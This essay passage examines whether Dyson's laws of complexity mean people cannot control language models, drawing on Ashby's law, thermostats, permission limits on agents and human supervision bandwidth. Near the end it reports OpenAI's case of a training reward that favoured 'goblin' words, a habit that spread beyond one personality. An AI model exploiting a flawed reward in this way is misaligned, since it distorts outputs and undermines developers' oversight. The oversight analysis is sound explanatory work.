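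1. Any effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. Dyson calls this Ashby's law, after W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication.
2. A complex system is its own simplest description. Dyson attributes this to John von Neumann.
3. A system simple enough to understand won't be complicated enough to behave intelligently, and one complicated enough to behave intelligently will be too complicated to understand.

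These laws are about complexity and don't mention analog computing, so if they are true, they apply just as well to a large digital program. Even if language models were analog in Dyson's sense, the laws would give no extra reason to think that people can't control them.

The second law resembles Wolfram's thesis and allows the same exceptions. Describing every molecule in a gas would take an enormous list, yet an engineer can predict the gas's pressure from its temperature, volume and quantity. A language model also differs from an organism because its developer already has a complete description of it. The weights may be too complicated to summarise, but a company can copy them and test the copy thousands of times before using the original.

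Whether Dyson's third law holds depends on what "understand" means. The programmers of a traditional chess program know why it prefers one position to another, since they wrote the rules for scoring positions. They still can't predict its moves in most games, and it may play far better than they do. Language models fit the law better, since nobody understands their weights in comparable detail. But that is an observation about current models, and Dyson doesn't prove that it must hold for every intelligent system.

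Dyson sees a loophole in the third law, because people can build something they don't understand. He concludes that "Provably 'good' AI is a myth". The current state of verification supports his conclusion for today's language models. But the aircraft networks show that engineers can prove some important properties of a trained network, even though nobody programmed its weights by hand.

### What Ashby's law requires

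Ashby's law, from his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, is narrower than Dyson's version. It concerns variety, the number of different states something can take. A regulator needs enough different responses to counter the disturbances that would otherwise push the result off target. Suppose there are nine disturbances and, for any given response, each leads to a different result. A regulator with three responses can reduce the nine results to three at best. To get the same result every time, it would need nine responses.

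A thermostat shows the difference between the two versions. The air in a living room contains roughly 10²⁷ molecules, and the thermostat may have only two responses, heating on and heating off. It can still keep the temperature within a degree or so, which should be impossible by Dyson's version. Ashby's law explains why it works, since an open window and a cold night both cool the room and the same response counters both. The law also explains why the thermostat fails in a heatwave, when it has no response that cools the air.

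Dyson's wording is closer to a theorem that Ashby and Roger Conant published in 1970 as *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. But the model it requires can be very simple. It only has to distinguish situations that need different responses, which for a thermostat are "too cold" and "warm enough".

The variety a controller of a language model needs therefore depends on the controller's goal. An operator can stop an agent from deleting files by removing its permission to delete them. As long as the permission system has no gaps, this works whatever the agent plans, and nobody has to predict or understand the plan. Making sure that every answer is true is much harder, because answers can be wrong in countless ways, and each may need a different correction.

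Similarly, the company that runs the traffic map, Dyson's example of a system without central control, can't predict each driver's route. But it can mark a road as closed, and most drivers who follow the map will go another way.

### Systems that change while they run

Another argument is that human programmers can't keep up with systems that adapt as they run. In most of today's language models, only the context changes during use, for example when an agent saves notes about its work. The operator can read the notes, delete them or restore an earlier version.

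If the weights change, each update is still a computed step. An engineer who has recorded the starting weights, the training examples and their order can recalculate the new weights, provided the additions also happen in the same order. Nobody can calculate future weights in advance without also predicting the system's users, because those weights depend on future examples. The operator can test each new set of weights before putting it into service, but only if each round of tests finishes before the next update.

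Models can indeed write too fast for people to supervise them. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each write 100 tokens per second. A person reads about five or six tokens per second, so it would take around 180,000 people to read everything as it appeared. Other programs can do some of the checking, but people then have to rely on those programs.

People can lose control of ordinary software in the same way. On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Technicians had failed to install new code on one of its servers, and an old, unused part of the program began to send millions of unwanted orders. People had written this conventional digital program line by line, but it acted faster than people could work out what was wrong.

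Opacity can cause trouble even when there are months to investigate. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models unexpectedly began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures more often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time. The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated in a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

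OpenAI traced the habit to the training for that personality, in which a reward had unintentionally favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. Mentions also rose in answers produced without the Nerdy instructions, and OpenAI says the evidence suggests the habit spread there from the personality training.

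OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. The company had withdrawn the personality in March 2026, and it removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its programming tool, it added a prompt instruction to suppress mentions of goblins. This instruction changed the model's context but not its weights.
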